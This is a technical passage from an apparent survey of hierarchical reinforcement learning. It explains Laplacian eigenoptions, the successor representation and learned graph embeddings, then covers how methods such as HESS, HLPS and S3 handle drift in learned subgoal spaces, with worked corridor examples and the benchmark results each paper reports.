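where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. The first part is a weighted average of future entries. The worker therefore does best by reaching states with high entries soon and staying there.

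### When a skill ends

Machado and colleagues give the worker an extra action, *terminate*, which is worth zero, and an eigenoption ends in any state from which no other action has a positive expected return. Unlike HIRO's subgoals, an eigenoption doesn't last for a fixed number of steps, and unlike HAC, it doesn't test whether the worker is within a tolerance.

They prove that every eigenoption has at least one such state if the number of states is finite and γ is below 1. This follows from the formula above because, at the state with the highest entry, a weighted average of later entries cannot exceed the current entry, so the return from moving on is at most zero.

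A skill may have more than one end state. The third eigenvector has the value 0.5 at both ends of the corridor, so a worker that starts in state 2 walks to state 1, while one that starts in state 3 walks to state 4. From state 1 the worker could cross to the other end, but it would lose 1 immediately and regain 1 two steps later. With γ = 0.9 that is a net loss of 0.19, so it stops at state 1. The manager cannot use this eigenvector to choose between the two ends, because both satisfy the same instruction. In larger environments a skill can also stop at a minor peak when discounting outweighs the gain from reaching a higher one.

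### The successor representation

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no list of links from which to build L. It can instead learn the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The entry Ψ(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows a given policy. If T is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, then Ψ = (I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

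Suppose the agent in the corridor moves left or right at random and stays put when it walks into an end wall. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in state 1 makes an expected 3.97 discounted visits to state 1, 2.63 to state 2, 1.87 to state 3 and 1.53 to state 4. These add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). The agent can adjust its estimates of these values a little after each step, so it never has to store the whole graph.

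Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues used this matrix to find eigenoptions in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017). They rely on a theorem, which they credit to Stachenfeld and colleagues, that under a uniformly random policy, multiplying an eigenvector of Ψ by D^(1/2)/γ gives an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2)(D − A)D^(−1/2). The order of the eigenvalues is reversed, so the smoothest eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues of Ψ. In the corridor, the four eigenvectors in the table have eigenvalues of 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61. This reversal is useful because noise disturbs estimates of the largest eigenvalues less than estimates of the smallest.

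The scaling by D^(1/2) is harmless if every state has the same number of actions. The corridor meets this condition when a bump into the wall counts as a link from the end state to itself. Without those links, the scaling can change where a skill ends. In a ten-state corridor, the second eigenvector of Ψ has entries at an end state and its neighbour that are in the ratio 1 to 0.94. The end state has one link and its neighbour has two, so scaling by the square root of the degree makes the ratio 1 to 1.33. A skill based on Ψ would reach the end, but one based on the normalised Laplacian would stop one state short. Machado and colleagues suspect that the treatment of corners explains why the two versions explored somewhat differently in their tests.

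### The link with slow features

Slow feature analysis can also produce these eigenvectors. Machado and colleagues credit Henning Sprekeler, who showed in 2011 that the two methods are equivalent for a specific choice of link weights. One way to connect the methods is to weight each link by how often the agent crosses it. The Laplacian's sum of squared differences then becomes the average squared change from one time step to the next, which slow feature analysis minimises. The variance constraint must also weight each state by how often the agent visits it.

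The equivalence also requires that slow feature analysis can assign any value to any state. If it is limited to a restricted family of functions, such as linear functions of the pixels, it only approximates the eigenvectors.

LESSON replaces the variance constraint with a margin over c steps, which makes a large difference for rare events. For example, a switch that flips once every 500 steps, and is −1 in half the data and 1 in the other half, has a variance of 1 and an average squared change of 4/500, or 0.008. The corridor's second eigenvector, scaled to the same variance, has an average squared change of 0.586 under the random policy. The Laplacian would therefore rank the switch as extremely smooth, whereas encoding it would barely reduce LESSON's loss.

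### Training a network to find the eigenvectors

Exact eigenvectors require a matrix with a row for every state, and the cost of the calculation grows with the cube of the number of states. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018) avoided this with the graph-drawing objective. It trains a network with d outputs to minimise the average, over observed moves, of

the sum over i = 1, …, d of (f_i(s) − f_i(s′))²

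A penalty keeps the outputs at unit length and at right angles to one another, so they cannot all become constant or identical. Each training step needs only a batch of moves from the agent's experience.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, point out that this loss has infinitely many solutions, because rotating a correct set of eigenvectors does not change it. For example, the corridor's second and third eigenvectors have a combined loss of 0.586 + 2 = 2.586. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

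(0.815, −0.162, −0.545, −0.108) and (0.108, 0.545, 0.162, −0.815)

and the total is still 2.586. The original second eigenvector rewards every step from state 4 towards state 1. The first of the rotated vectors charges the worker 0.44 for the initial step and pays it only afterwards.

Rotating the space would change an eigenoption's reward, because that reward uses one axis at a time, but it would not affect a worker rewarded for closeness to a point, as with Dwiel and colleagues' robot-arm subgoals.

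Wang and colleagues fix this by giving the outputs decreasing weights. With weights of 2 and 1, the objective is 2 × 0.586 + 2 = 3.17 for the correct pair and 3.88 for the rotated pair. They prove that the true eigenvectors are then the only solution, provided the d smallest eigenvalues are distinct and the outputs stay in the span of the first d eigenvectors.

They tested both objectives in two grid environments, each with coordinate and image inputs, and in two continuous environments. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true eigenvectors, the older objective scored between 0.22 and 0.31, averaged over three runs. The weighted one scored between 0.96 and 0.99 in five of the six settings and 0.78 in the sixth, a continuous maze. Skills from the older objective all lasted a similarly short time, so agents using them needed many more steps to reach distant rooms.

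Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, found that the uniqueness proof assumes the outputs satisfy the constraints exactly, while in practice training only penalizes violations. As a result, the points where training can settle never coincide exactly with the eigenvectors, and rotated solutions are still possible. The best penalty strength also varies between environments. Researchers had chosen it by comparing the result with the true eigenvectors, which an agent in a new environment does not have.

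Their method makes three changes:

- Training adjusts each output to be at right angles only to the outputs before it, so later ones cannot pull earlier ones out of place.
- Additional variables, one for each constraint, change until the outputs satisfy the constraints. In the process they reveal the eigenvalues, which the earlier objectives do not supply.
- The penalty grows during training.

Gomez and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors in the correct order are the only stable solution if all eigenvalues differ and the penalty strength is above 2. They also compared their method with the weighted objective in 12 grid environments, with 60 runs in each. The weighted objective failed completely in the two smallest mazes and partly in the two largest grids. The new method came close to the true eigenvectors in all but one environment, where it was still more accurate than the weighted objective.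 The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in nine of the 12 environments.

The exception is GridRoomSym-4. If the grid is symmetric, as its name suggests, some of its eigenvalues may be equal or nearly equal, which would make it a hard case for this theorem. Gomez and colleagues removed the extra variables in only one maze, where the eigenvectors were just as accurate without them, so the main practical benefit of these variables may be the eigenvalues.

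### Few skills hurt, many help

Eigenoptions are meant to help an agent explore before it has found any reward. Machado and colleagues measured exploration by diffusion time, the expected number of steps a randomly acting agent needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. They measured it in an open 10-by-10 grid, an I-shaped maze and a grid of four rooms.

Adding the first few eigenoptions made exploration worse than taking single steps alone. A long eigenoption can undo dozens of random steps, so an agent with only a few eigenoptions keeps returning to the same places. With enough eigenoptions, diffusion time fell well below a random walk's. Eigenoptions based on less smooth eigenvectors end sooner and take the agent to other parts of the environment. In the open grid, for example, the fourth eigenoption ended about twice as often as the second.

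Skills that lead to doorways are a popular alternative to eigenoptions. In the four-room grid, they increased diffusion time because the agent moved between rooms without exploring their corners. The fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

In a second test, the agent had to reach one corner from the opposite one. It chose at random between single steps and eigenoptions for 250 episodes of 100 steps, or 500 episodes in the four rooms, and learned a policy over single steps from this experience. Averaged over 100 trials, performance was best with 64 eigenoptions. Because no manager was trained, the results are evidence about exploration but provide little evidence about how well a manager could plan with eigenoptions.

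In the successor-representation paper, Machado and colleagues found that estimates from only 100 episodes produced skills that considerably reduced diffusion time in the four rooms. Skills that lead to randomly chosen states had helped only when there were hundreds of them.

Their results on Atari games are weaker evidence. For each of four games, they trained a network on 500,000 samples from a random policy, then chose whichever action gave the highest reward on the next step. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some of the resulting skills ended at places that other researchers had hand-picked as good subgoals. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the method was ineffective, perhaps because avoiding cars requires looking more than one step ahead. In the earlier paper, which used the console's memory instead of its screen, the researchers did find a *Freeway* skill that scored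 28 points without using the game's reward, but they had to look through 1,024 skills to find it.

### Covering options and deep covering eigenoptions

Jinnai, Park and colleagues' covering options (2019) use the second eigenvector differently, adding a skill that connects the states with its highest and lowest entries. Unlike an eigenoption, this skill has a specific state as its destination. In the four-state corridor, it links state 1 to state 4 and turns the corridor into a loop, which raises the second eigenvalue from 0.586 to 2. If the agent starts in state 1 and never walks into a wall, the expected number of random decisions it needs to visit every state falls from 9 to 6. The saving is in decisions, because the skill still takes three steps to cross the corridor.

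Covering eigenoptions combine this repeated search for unexplored areas with the eigenoption reward. The agent explores, computes eigenvectors from what it has seen, learns skills from them, and uses those skills to explore further. Klissarov and Machado (2023) report in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* that this method covers the four-room grid more than ten times as efficiently as a random walk.

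Klissarov and Machado's own version, deep covering eigenoptions, uses neural networks throughout and trains the eigenvectors with Wang and colleagues' weighted loss. The termination rule no longer works well because it requires accurate values, and a network's estimates contain errors. They therefore end each skill at random with probability 1/10 per step, so it lasts ten steps on average, whether or not the worker has reached the subgoal. When the agent explores, it sometimes follows a randomly chosen skill instead of taking a single random action.

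They first tested the method on a grid of nine rooms, a maze and a small Rubik's cube, all with a 15 per cent chance that a random action replaces the chosen one. Over 30 runs, it did at least as well as established exploration methods, including one that received exact counts of how often it had visited each state. The advantage was largest in the maze. The results include the time the agent spent learning its skills, which matters because, as Klissarov and colleagues argue in their overview, the benefits of a hierarchy have to outweigh the effort of discovering it.

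In a later version, the agent learned the eigenvectors, the skills and the task at the same time. In two 3D navigation tasks, with ten runs each, it was the only method that consistently earned reward. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it averaged 2,500 points over five runs after a few million steps. Random network distillation, an exploration method that rewards states a network predicts badly, passed that score within the first 200 million steps of its original 2-billion-step run. Klissarov and Machado did not have the resources to run their own agent for 2 billion steps.

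In one grid task, the agent had to fetch a key and return to its starting point to leave through a door. The smoothest learned feature increased when the agent picked up the key and then along the route back. This agrees with the calculation for the rare switch. Picking up the key moves the agent into a second copy of the rooms, which has only a few links to the first, and smooth eigenvectors separate sparsely connected regions.

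### Distance in the Laplacian space

A manager could also use the Laplacian representation in the ordinary way, by specifying a point and rewarding the worker for getting closer to it. Gomez and colleagues say that Euclidean distance in this space correlates with the time needed to travel between states. In the corridor, the correlation depends heavily on how many eigenvectors f keeps. The table gives distances for four pairs of states, and its last column uses the second and third eigenvectors, each divided by the square root of its eigenvalue.

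| Pair | Steps apart | Second only | Second and third | All four | Second and third, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.71 |

With the second eigenvector alone, distance grows with the number of steps. Adding the third puts state 4 closer than state 3 to state 1, so a worker sent from state 4 to state 1 would lose reward by taking the first correct step. With all four eigenvectors, every pair of states is the same distance apart, so the distance gives no guidance. This happens in any graph, because the full set of eigenvectors maps the states to unit vectors at right angles to each other.

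Wang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained agents to reach goals in a grid of rooms and a maze. A reward based on one of the smoothest eigenvectors worked significantly better than one based on distance in all ten dimensions. The weakness of using a single dimension is that all states with the same entry get the same reward.

Another remedy is to rescale the eigenvectors. In 2023, several of the same researchers proposed a reachability-aware Laplacian representation, which divides each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue to reduce the influence of the less smooth ones. If f keeps all the non-constant eigenvectors, the squared distance between two states in the corridor equals the number of steps between them. With only two eigenvectors, as in the table, the distances from state 1 are already in the correct order.

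In general, the rescaled squared distance between two states is proportional to commute time, the expected number of steps a random walker takes to go from one to the other and back. In a corridor, this is proportional to the number of steps between them, but this is not true in general when there are loops. In a loop of four states, neighbours have a squared distance of 0.75 and opposite states have a squared distance of 1, although opposite states are twice as many steps apart. The extra route makes the opposite state easier for a random walker to find. The rescaling also depends on accurate eigenvalues, so the method of Gomez and colleagues is useful here.

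### What the agent's behaviour does to the space

All these calculations assume that the graph reflects how the environment works. If an agent builds the graph from its own experience, the graph also reflects how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent crosses the link between states 2 and 3 only a tenth as often as the other two links, so that link gets a weight of 0.1. The second eigenvector becomes (0.524, 0.474, −0.474, −0.524). The worker now receives a reward of 0.95 for the middle step and 0.05 for each of the others, although each is still a single step. The space represents a barrier that doesn't exist in the environment, and a worker rewarded by distance would have little reason to move within either half of the corridor.

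The online version of deep covering eigenoptions recomputes its features as the policy changes, so they describe the agent's current behaviour. Klissarov and Machado present this as an answer to the complaint that Laplacian methods depend on the policy. However, the features still depend on the policy, and recomputing them keeps changing the reward for a given skill.

One-way steps cause a different problem. The usual Laplacian requires a symmetric matrix, so it treats every step as reversible. Suppose the corridor has a ledge, so that an agent that drops from state 2 to state 3 cannot climb back. An undirected graph still produces the same second eigenvector as before, and states 2 and 3 appear to be neighbours in both directions. Eigenoptions still work fairly well, because a worker that cannot climb the ledge stops at its foot, but a manager that measures distance would keep setting subgoals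 just above the ledge.

The successor representation preserves the direction of travel. Its second eigenvector for the corridor with the ledge is proportional to (1, 0.618, 0, 0). A worker above the ledge can earn reward for approaching the drop or for moving away from it, and a worker below earns nothing for any move. But the matrix is no longer symmetric, and such matrices can have complex eigenvalues, which do not define a reward directly.

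A fall is also a one-way step if the ant lands on its back and cannot get up. If the data contain many upright and many overturned ants, connected only by rare falls, the smoothest feature of an undirected graph might separate the two groups. Since each eigenvector yields two skills, one worker would then earn reward for flipping the ant onto its back and the other for getting it upright again, which is impossible. This is a prediction from the mathematics, as the tests described here used grids, video games, simple navigation and a Rubik's cube, but no walking robot that could fall.

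The graph contains only states the agent has visited, so the quality of the space depends on how well the agent has already explored. If the agent has seen only states 1 and 2, the second eigenvector is (0.707, −0.707), and one of the two skills ends at state 2, the edge of the known area. That is a good place to explore from, provided the agent then updates its eigenvectors.

Many experiments avoid this difficulty by collecting data from random starting points across the whole environment, as Wang and colleagues and Gomez and colleagues did. Klissarov and Machado object that this gives the agent a complete picture of the task without requiring it to explore, and they cite later evidence that such methods depend on this advantage. Their own agents learned useful skills from pixels without random restarts.

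### G4RL: a graph embedding inside a two-level agent

A more recent method, G4RL (2025), adds information from a state graph to HIRO and similar agents. In *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, the agent builds a graph with a fixed number of nodes as it explores. It adds a node whenever it meets a state that differs enough from all the stored ones, and counts how often it moves between each pair of nodes. When the graph is full, a new node replaces the oldest.

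A network E then learns to map each state to a vector. For every pair of nodes u and v, training minimises

(E(u) · E(v) − A(u, v)/A_max)²

where A(u, v) is the number of moves between the nodes and A_max is the largest such number in the graph. The worker's reward combines the usual distance with the learned product:

worker reward = −‖s′ − g‖² + α E(s′) · E(g)

where α sets the weight of the second term. Two states on either side of a wall are close in coordinates but have no moves between them, so the second term should be low when the first is misleading. The manager receives a similar bonus for choosing subgoals with a high product with the current state, which encourages it to set subgoals within reach.

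G4RL's embedding is not Laplacian, and the paper mentions the Laplacian only as a possibility for future work, but the two are related. If every node has the same total link weight, A and the Laplacian have the same eigenvectors, and the best low-dimensional fit to A uses the smoothest of them. G4RL's target is more local than travel time. A node three moves from the subgoal and one thirty moves away both have a target of zero, so the loss itself does not distinguish them. The product is also not a distance, and a neighbouring state with a longer vector can score higher than the subgoal.

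The experiments added G4RL to HIRO and three later two-level methods, in ant tasks with coordinates and with images. Averaged over 20 runs, the methods learned faster and reached better final results with G4RL in every environment, including Ant Push and Ant Fall, where a misplaced block makes some changes irreversible and so an undirected graph is partly wrong. The distance term may have limited the effect of these errors, since it stays in the reward whatever the graph contains. Adding G4RL roughly doubled the running time, mostly because the agent compares each new state with the stored nodes. Comparing states only every five or ten steps removed much of the added time, with a small loss in success rate.

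## When the subgoal space shifts during training: HESS and HLPS

FeUdal Networks, LESSON and G4RL all train the representation map f while the manager and worker are still learning to use it. Each update to f changes where it maps states, so a subgoal that referred to one place before the update may refer to another afterwards. HESS and HLPS are two attempts to limit this representation drift.

### What happens to one stored transition

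Suppose the manager sets the subgoal (2, 0), and the worker ends in a state that f maps to (2, 0.1). The worker receives a reward of −0.1, and the agent stores the transition in its replay buffer. Training then updates f, and the same state now maps to (1.2, 0.9). Its distance from (2, 0) is √(0.8² + 0.9²), so the same behaviour would now receive a reward of about −1.20.

The reward can never change by more than the distance the image moves. Here the image moved about 1.13 and the reward fell about 1.10. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar limit for training language models on human preferences with an extra learned reward.

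If the worker keeps learning from the stored reward of −0.1, it learns to value an end state that no longer counts as close to (2, 0). Recomputing the reward corrects the stored data, but the worker still heads for the old place when given the subgoal (2, 0) until further training changes its policy.

For the manager, (2, 0) is an action, and its buffer records the state that action led to and the task reward that followed. Once the worker has adapted to the new map, the same action leads to a different state. The old record is then wrong about the transition, and correcting the worker's reward will not fix it.

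Drift also makes unreliable the visit counts that some agents use to find rarely explored places. Suppose the agent divides the subgoal space into squares one unit wide and has visited this state 50 times. After the update, the state falls in a different square, which may have a count of zero, so a familiar place looks new. Any state that moves into the old square takes on its count of 50 and looks familiar. Wider squares would hide a shift this small but distinguish fewer places.

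If subgoals are displacements, as in HIRO, an update that shifts every state's representation by the same amount is harmless because all displacements stay the same. HESS and HLPS use absolute points, so even a uniform shift changes what a stored subgoal means.

### HESS: holding the well-fitted states in place

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, introduced HESS, which a later version of the paper presents as active hierarchical exploration. HESS trains f with nearly the same loss as LESSON and adds a penalty for changing it:

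penalty = the average over stored states of λ(s) × ‖f(s) − f_old(s)‖

Here f_old is the map just before the update. The weight λ(s) is 0.1 for the 30 per cent of stored states with the lowest training loss, and zero for the rest. Li and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring whose stiffness depends on the state. The penalty resists changes to f where it already fits well and leaves f free to change where the agent has just begun to explore.

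If the state in the example were among the 30 per cent, moving its image would add 0.1 × 1.13, or about 0.11, to its loss. Training would still move the image if the rest of the loss fell by more than that. Small changes can add up, because each update has a new f_old. Twenty updates of 0.05 in the same direction would move an image one unit.

HESS combines this penalty with three other measures, including prioritised sampling, which trains f more often on the transitions it fits worst. Prioritised sampling speeds up learning in new regions but makes each update larger, so it would probably increase drift without the penalty.

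The second is to update f only once every 100 episodes. With episodes of 500 steps, a subgoal keeps its meaning for 50,000 steps at a time. Each update uses 50,000 batches, about one per step, so HESS changes f less often without reducing the amount of training.

Finally, Li and colleagues give the worker f(s) as an input alongside the state, so that its reward function stays the same while f changes. An end state with the embedding (1.2, 0.9) always earns about −1.20 for the subgoal (2, 0), whichever version of f produced the embedding. However, the embedding of a given state still changes, so the worker has to adapt to drift in its observations instead of in its reward function.

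### Exploring with unreliable counts

HESS needs a stable space partly because it explores by counting visits. When it explores, it picks a subgoal from stored states near the current one, preferring those with low novelty scores. The score adds up the visit counts of a state and the states that tend to follow it, so a low score can indicate a little-visited region either nearby or far away.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the counts mix visits recorded under old and current versions of f. They therefore give older experience less weight and add a second measure, potential. To measure potential, HESS extends the chosen subgoal five units further in the same direction, gives the extended point to the worker, and records how close the worker comes. High potential means that the worker can make progress in that direction, even if the counts are wrong. Drift can also affect potential, because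 HESS measures it in the same space and averages it over the same squares.

Without potential, success rates were much lower. The agent's subgoals clustered in places with low counts but nowhere further to go, such as the corners of the maze.

### How stable HESS was

The experiments used ant, point-robot and cheetah tasks with sparse rewards, a fixed start and a distant target. On every task, averaged over five runs, HESS learned substantially better than three other exploration methods, a single-level agent and LESSON. LESSON has no special exploration strategy, so its failure on these tasks is weak evidence about drift.

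The ablations are more informative. Removing the penalty lowered performance, and removing both the penalty and prioritised sampling lowered it further. The effect was larger with image observations than with coordinates. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the map generalising well from coordinates.

To examine drift, they plotted the latent-space images of five trajectories through the ⊃-shaped maze at several points in training. With the penalty, the images of states near the start hardly moved after 250,000 steps, but without it, every part of the plot kept changing. At 250,000 steps, a manager at the start of the maze needed to choose a subgoal above the ant's position in the latent space. By 650,000 steps, it needed to choose one to the ant's right, so it had to learn a new action even though the maze and the correct route hadn't changed.

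### HLPS: a map with uncertainty

HLPS, the method in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, treats the image of a state as uncertain. A neural network first gives each state a provisional image, u. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, then treats u as a noisy measurement of the true image. It assumes in advance that similar states have similar images, and a kernel determines how strongly two images are related:

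κ(s, s′) = v × (1 + √3 D/ℓ) × exp(−√3 D/ℓ)

D is the Euclidean distance between the two states, ℓ is a length scale and v is the prior variance of an image. This is a Matérn kernel. With v = 1, it equals 0.78 for states half a length scale apart and 0.03 for states three length scales apart. For a set of states, the final images are

Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹U

where U contains the provisional images, C contains the kernel's value for every pair of states, and σ² is the noise variance. Training adjusts v, ℓ and σ² as well as the network.

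An example with two states shows how this affects drift. Suppose v = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and an update raises the first state's provisional image by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. If the states are half a length scale apart, the first state's final image rises by 0.67 and the second's by 0.21. The process shrinks the jump and spreads part of it to the neighbouring state. If the states are three length scales apart, the first state's final image rises by 0.80 and the second's hardly changes.

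But if the update raises both provisional images by 1, the two nearby states both rise by 0.88. The Gaussian process smooths the map across states but not across updates, so it does little against drift that moves a whole region together. HLPS has no penalty like HESS's for departing from the old map, and it updates the network at every step. Its three kernel and noise settings change more slowly, once every 100 steps and at a tenth of the network's learning rate.

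The process also estimates how uncertain each image is. With the same numbers, the variance is 1 for a state with no measurement, 0.2 when the state's own provisional image is the only measurement, and about 0.17 when there is also one from a state half a length scale away. In a little-explored region, there is less evidence about where an image belongs, so the process pulls the image towards its default value of zero. As the agent collects more experience there, the estimate relies more on the data. The paper argues that this helps the map adapt to new regions, where a deterministic map may fit badly. Uncertainty affects the agent only through the way the process averages the images. The worker's reward does not include the variance, and the manager gets no bonus for exploring uncertain places.

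During an episode, HLPS uses a faster calculation that updates the estimate one state at a time, much like a Kalman filter. The image of a state then depends on the states before it, so f is no longer strictly a function of the state alone. Two routes to the same state can produce different images and different rewards.

### A loss without a margin

HLPS, like LESSON, tries to keep consecutive states close together and states c steps apart further away. If d₁ and d_c are these two distances between final images, and e₁ and e_c are the corresponding distances between provisional images, the loss is

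(e₁ / e_c) × log(1 + exp(d₁ − d_c))

With d₁ = 0.1 and d_c = 1, the logarithm is 0.34. Raising d_c to 3 lowers it to 0.05. This loss keeps pushing two states apart, though more weakly as their distance grows, whereas LESSON's loss stops once they are a margin apart.

The researchers report that distances in HLPS's space roughly match the number of steps between states, even between the two ends of a maze. In the spaces of HESS and LESSON, the start and the target stay close together even though the path between them is long. Li and colleagues had also noticed this in HESS, and explain that their loss doesn't constrain states more than c steps apart. This mismatch is a separate problem from drift and would remain even if f stopped changing.

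### Results with and without noise

The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs. The noisy versions add random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the ant's x and y at every step. An agent succeeds if it comes within 1.5 units of the target, a stricter test than the 5 units used for HIRO.

| Task | HLPS | HESS | LESSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze, no noise | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
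| Ant Push, no noise | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Ant Fall, no noise | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Ant Maze, noise | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Ant Push, noise | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Ant Fall, noise | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ant Fall, noise, sparse reward | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Ant Fall, noise, sparse reward, images | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

HLPS has the highest score in every row. With noise, its lead over HESS shrinks slightly in Ant Maze and Ant Fall and grows slightly in Ant Push, so these figures don't clearly show that it copes better with noise. The noisy runs also lasted 10 million steps instead of 5 million, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In a separate test with noise of 0, 0.1 and 0.15, HLPS's performance fell less than the other two methods' did.

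On Ant Fall with sparse reward, HESS scores 0.29, well below LESSON's 0.54, even though HESS was designed for sparse rewards. The HLPS paper attributes this to HESS's visit counts, which it says misled exploration as the subgoal space changed. Its plots of Ant Fall show HESS's space shifting dramatically, while HLPS's shows no significant change after 5 million steps. The HESS paper's plots show a stable space, but its tasks had a fixed start and target. The tasks in the HLPS paper had noise, and randomly chosen starts and targets during training.

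The same paper tested a two-level agent that used the ant's true x and y as its subgoal space. That space cannot drift, and Nachum and colleagues had found it to be among the best available. Yet the agent scored only 0.64 on Ant Maze, 0.70 on Ant Push and 0.28 on Ant Fall without noise. Drift does not easily explain these scores, so other differences between the agents probably also account for some of HLPS's advantage.

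In the ablation, adding the Gaussian process while keeping a loss like LESSON's produced most of the improvement, and the new loss added a little more. HLPS also did better than HESS on two robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, scoring 0.62 against 0.48 on reaching and 0.54 against 0.21 on pushing.

### Freezing, slowing, anchoring and recomputing

Freezing f before the hierarchy starts to learn removes drift completely. *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this with a preliminary phase in which the agent invents tasks for itself and tries to solve them. Each task involves a physical change to the environment, so the embedding captures things the agent can control. The manager then learns to set subgoals in the resulting space. But the preliminary phase has to cover whatever the real task will require. LESSON, for example, did worse with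 f frozen early.

Slow updates keep the subgoal space stable but let the representation become outdated. HESS worked well with 50 to 150 episodes between updates, though 50 was slightly worse because the space was less stable. With 500 episodes between updates, the agent explored for 250,000 steps at a time using an outdated representation, and it could hardly learn the image version of Ant Maze.

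Anchoring is more selective, because it can protect the map near the start of a maze while f learns about the far end. But it relies on the training loss to choose which images to keep. HESS anchors the 30 per cent of states with the lowest loss even early in training, when their images may still be poor. A low loss also doesn't mean that an image is useful. LESSON's loss is just as low for an irrelevant signal that drifts steadily as for the ant's position, and HESS would protect either. Li and colleagues found that anchoring too large a share of the states could slow the learning of f and harm the policies.

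If the agent recomputes stored rewards, f can keep improving. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, explains that an agent can recompute the reward after changing a stored transition's goal because it needs only to know the reward function, which it does when the reward is intrinsic. The same applies when f changes instead of the goal. The agent runs the stored end state through the current f and measures the distance again.

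The manager's records need a different correction. The agent can replace the stored subgoal (2, 0) with (1.2, 0.9), the current image of the state the worker reached. Gürtler and colleagues relabel the manager's choices before storing them, which deals with a changing worker. But with a learned map, that would store (2, 0.1), which is out of date after the map's next update. The agent would therefore have to relabel each record when learning from it.

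HESS could recompute its visit counts in the same way, by running the whole buffer through the new map. The buffer holds a million steps, and each update of f trains on 50,000 batches of 100 samples, so a recount would probably take less compute than the update. The recount would miss any visits that had already left the buffer. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) does something similar for an agent that learns a series of tasks. After each task, the agent updates its embedding of behaviour and re-expresses all its saved behaviours in the new space.

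Even when every record is up to date, the manager and worker still have to relearn what each subgoal means after f changes. Recomputing therefore works best when f changes slowly enough for the policies to adapt, so it complements anchoring and slow updates more than it replaces them.

Some changes to f improve the subgoal space. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* plots G4RL's subgoal space from episode 2,000 to episode 8,000, and the space gradually comes to match the connections between states. Preventing that change would have kept the records accurate but left the space less useful. The damage from drift also depends on its timing. Early in training, the policies have learned little that drift could disrupt, and f still needs to improve a lot, so it could make sense to let f change quickly at first and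 anchor it more strongly later. HESS keeps the strength of its penalty and the share of anchored states fixed throughout training.

### Stable maps and stable choices in 2026

Zhang and Xing's method, ASI, stabilises the map with HESS's penalty and adds a better way to choose subgoals. It divides the latent space into squares and builds a graph whose links record the fewest steps the agent has taken between squares. In some episodes it uses the graph to plan a route to the edge of the explored area. It also trains both policies to follow good routes pieced together from past experience. The agent updates the graph as f changes.

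Over five runs, ASI learned faster than HESS and LESSON in the ⊃-shaped maze and did much better in two mazes that were more complicated. Since ASI and HESS stabilise f in the same way, the improvement over HESS comes from how ASI chooses subgoals and trains the policies. In a four-room maze, a method with fixed x and y subgoals learned a little faster and more steadily than ASI. Zhang and Xing explain that ASI needs extra time to learn a good space and align the policies with it. They also warn that the graph's routes may be invalid in changing environments such as Ant Push.

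Stable Subgoal Selection (S3), a 2026 method from Srivastava and Jerath, specifies subgoals as displacements in the state space, as HIRO does, so it has no learned map to stabilise. The worker still changes during training, and S3 encourages the manager to choose subgoals whose outcomes it can predict.

A network learns to predict where the worker will be after c steps, given the current state and the subgoal. Its prediction is a mixture of several Gaussians, so it can represent distinct outcomes, such as a block sliding left or right. S3 sums the variance of this prediction over all coordinates and penalises the manager in proportion to the total. If a subgoal leaves a block near −1 or near 1 with equal probability, with a variance of 0.01 around each position, the total variance is 1.01. A subgoal that leaves the block near one position, with a variance of 0.04, gets a much smaller penalty.

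S3's algorithm adds each penalty back at the manager's next decision. If the penalty's weight stays constant, only the last penalty remains in the episode's undiscounted total. This is meant to give the manager earlier feedback without changing which policy is best.

After 5 million steps, across five runs, S3 succeeded on 37 per cent of Ant Fall episodes, compared with 6 per cent for HIRO and none for HRAC, the method S3 builds on. On Ant Push, S3 scored 19 per cent, HIRO 13 and HRAC 18, but the error margins were too large to tell them apart. On Ant Maze, S3 and HRAC both scored 83 per cent. The gain on Ant Fall makes sense, since mistakes with the block are irreversible there.

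One obvious risk is that the worker learns to stay still, since that is the most predictable thing it can do. In Srivastava and Jerath's plots of Ant Push, the worker's end states moved closer to the subgoal during training instead of collapsing around the starting point. The experiments did not include HESS, HLPS or any other agent with a learned subgoal space. If f were drifting, S3's network would have the same problem as the manager, because its records would pair old subgoals with outcomes they no longer produce.

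## Subgoal spaces taken from a value function: HIQL and its successors

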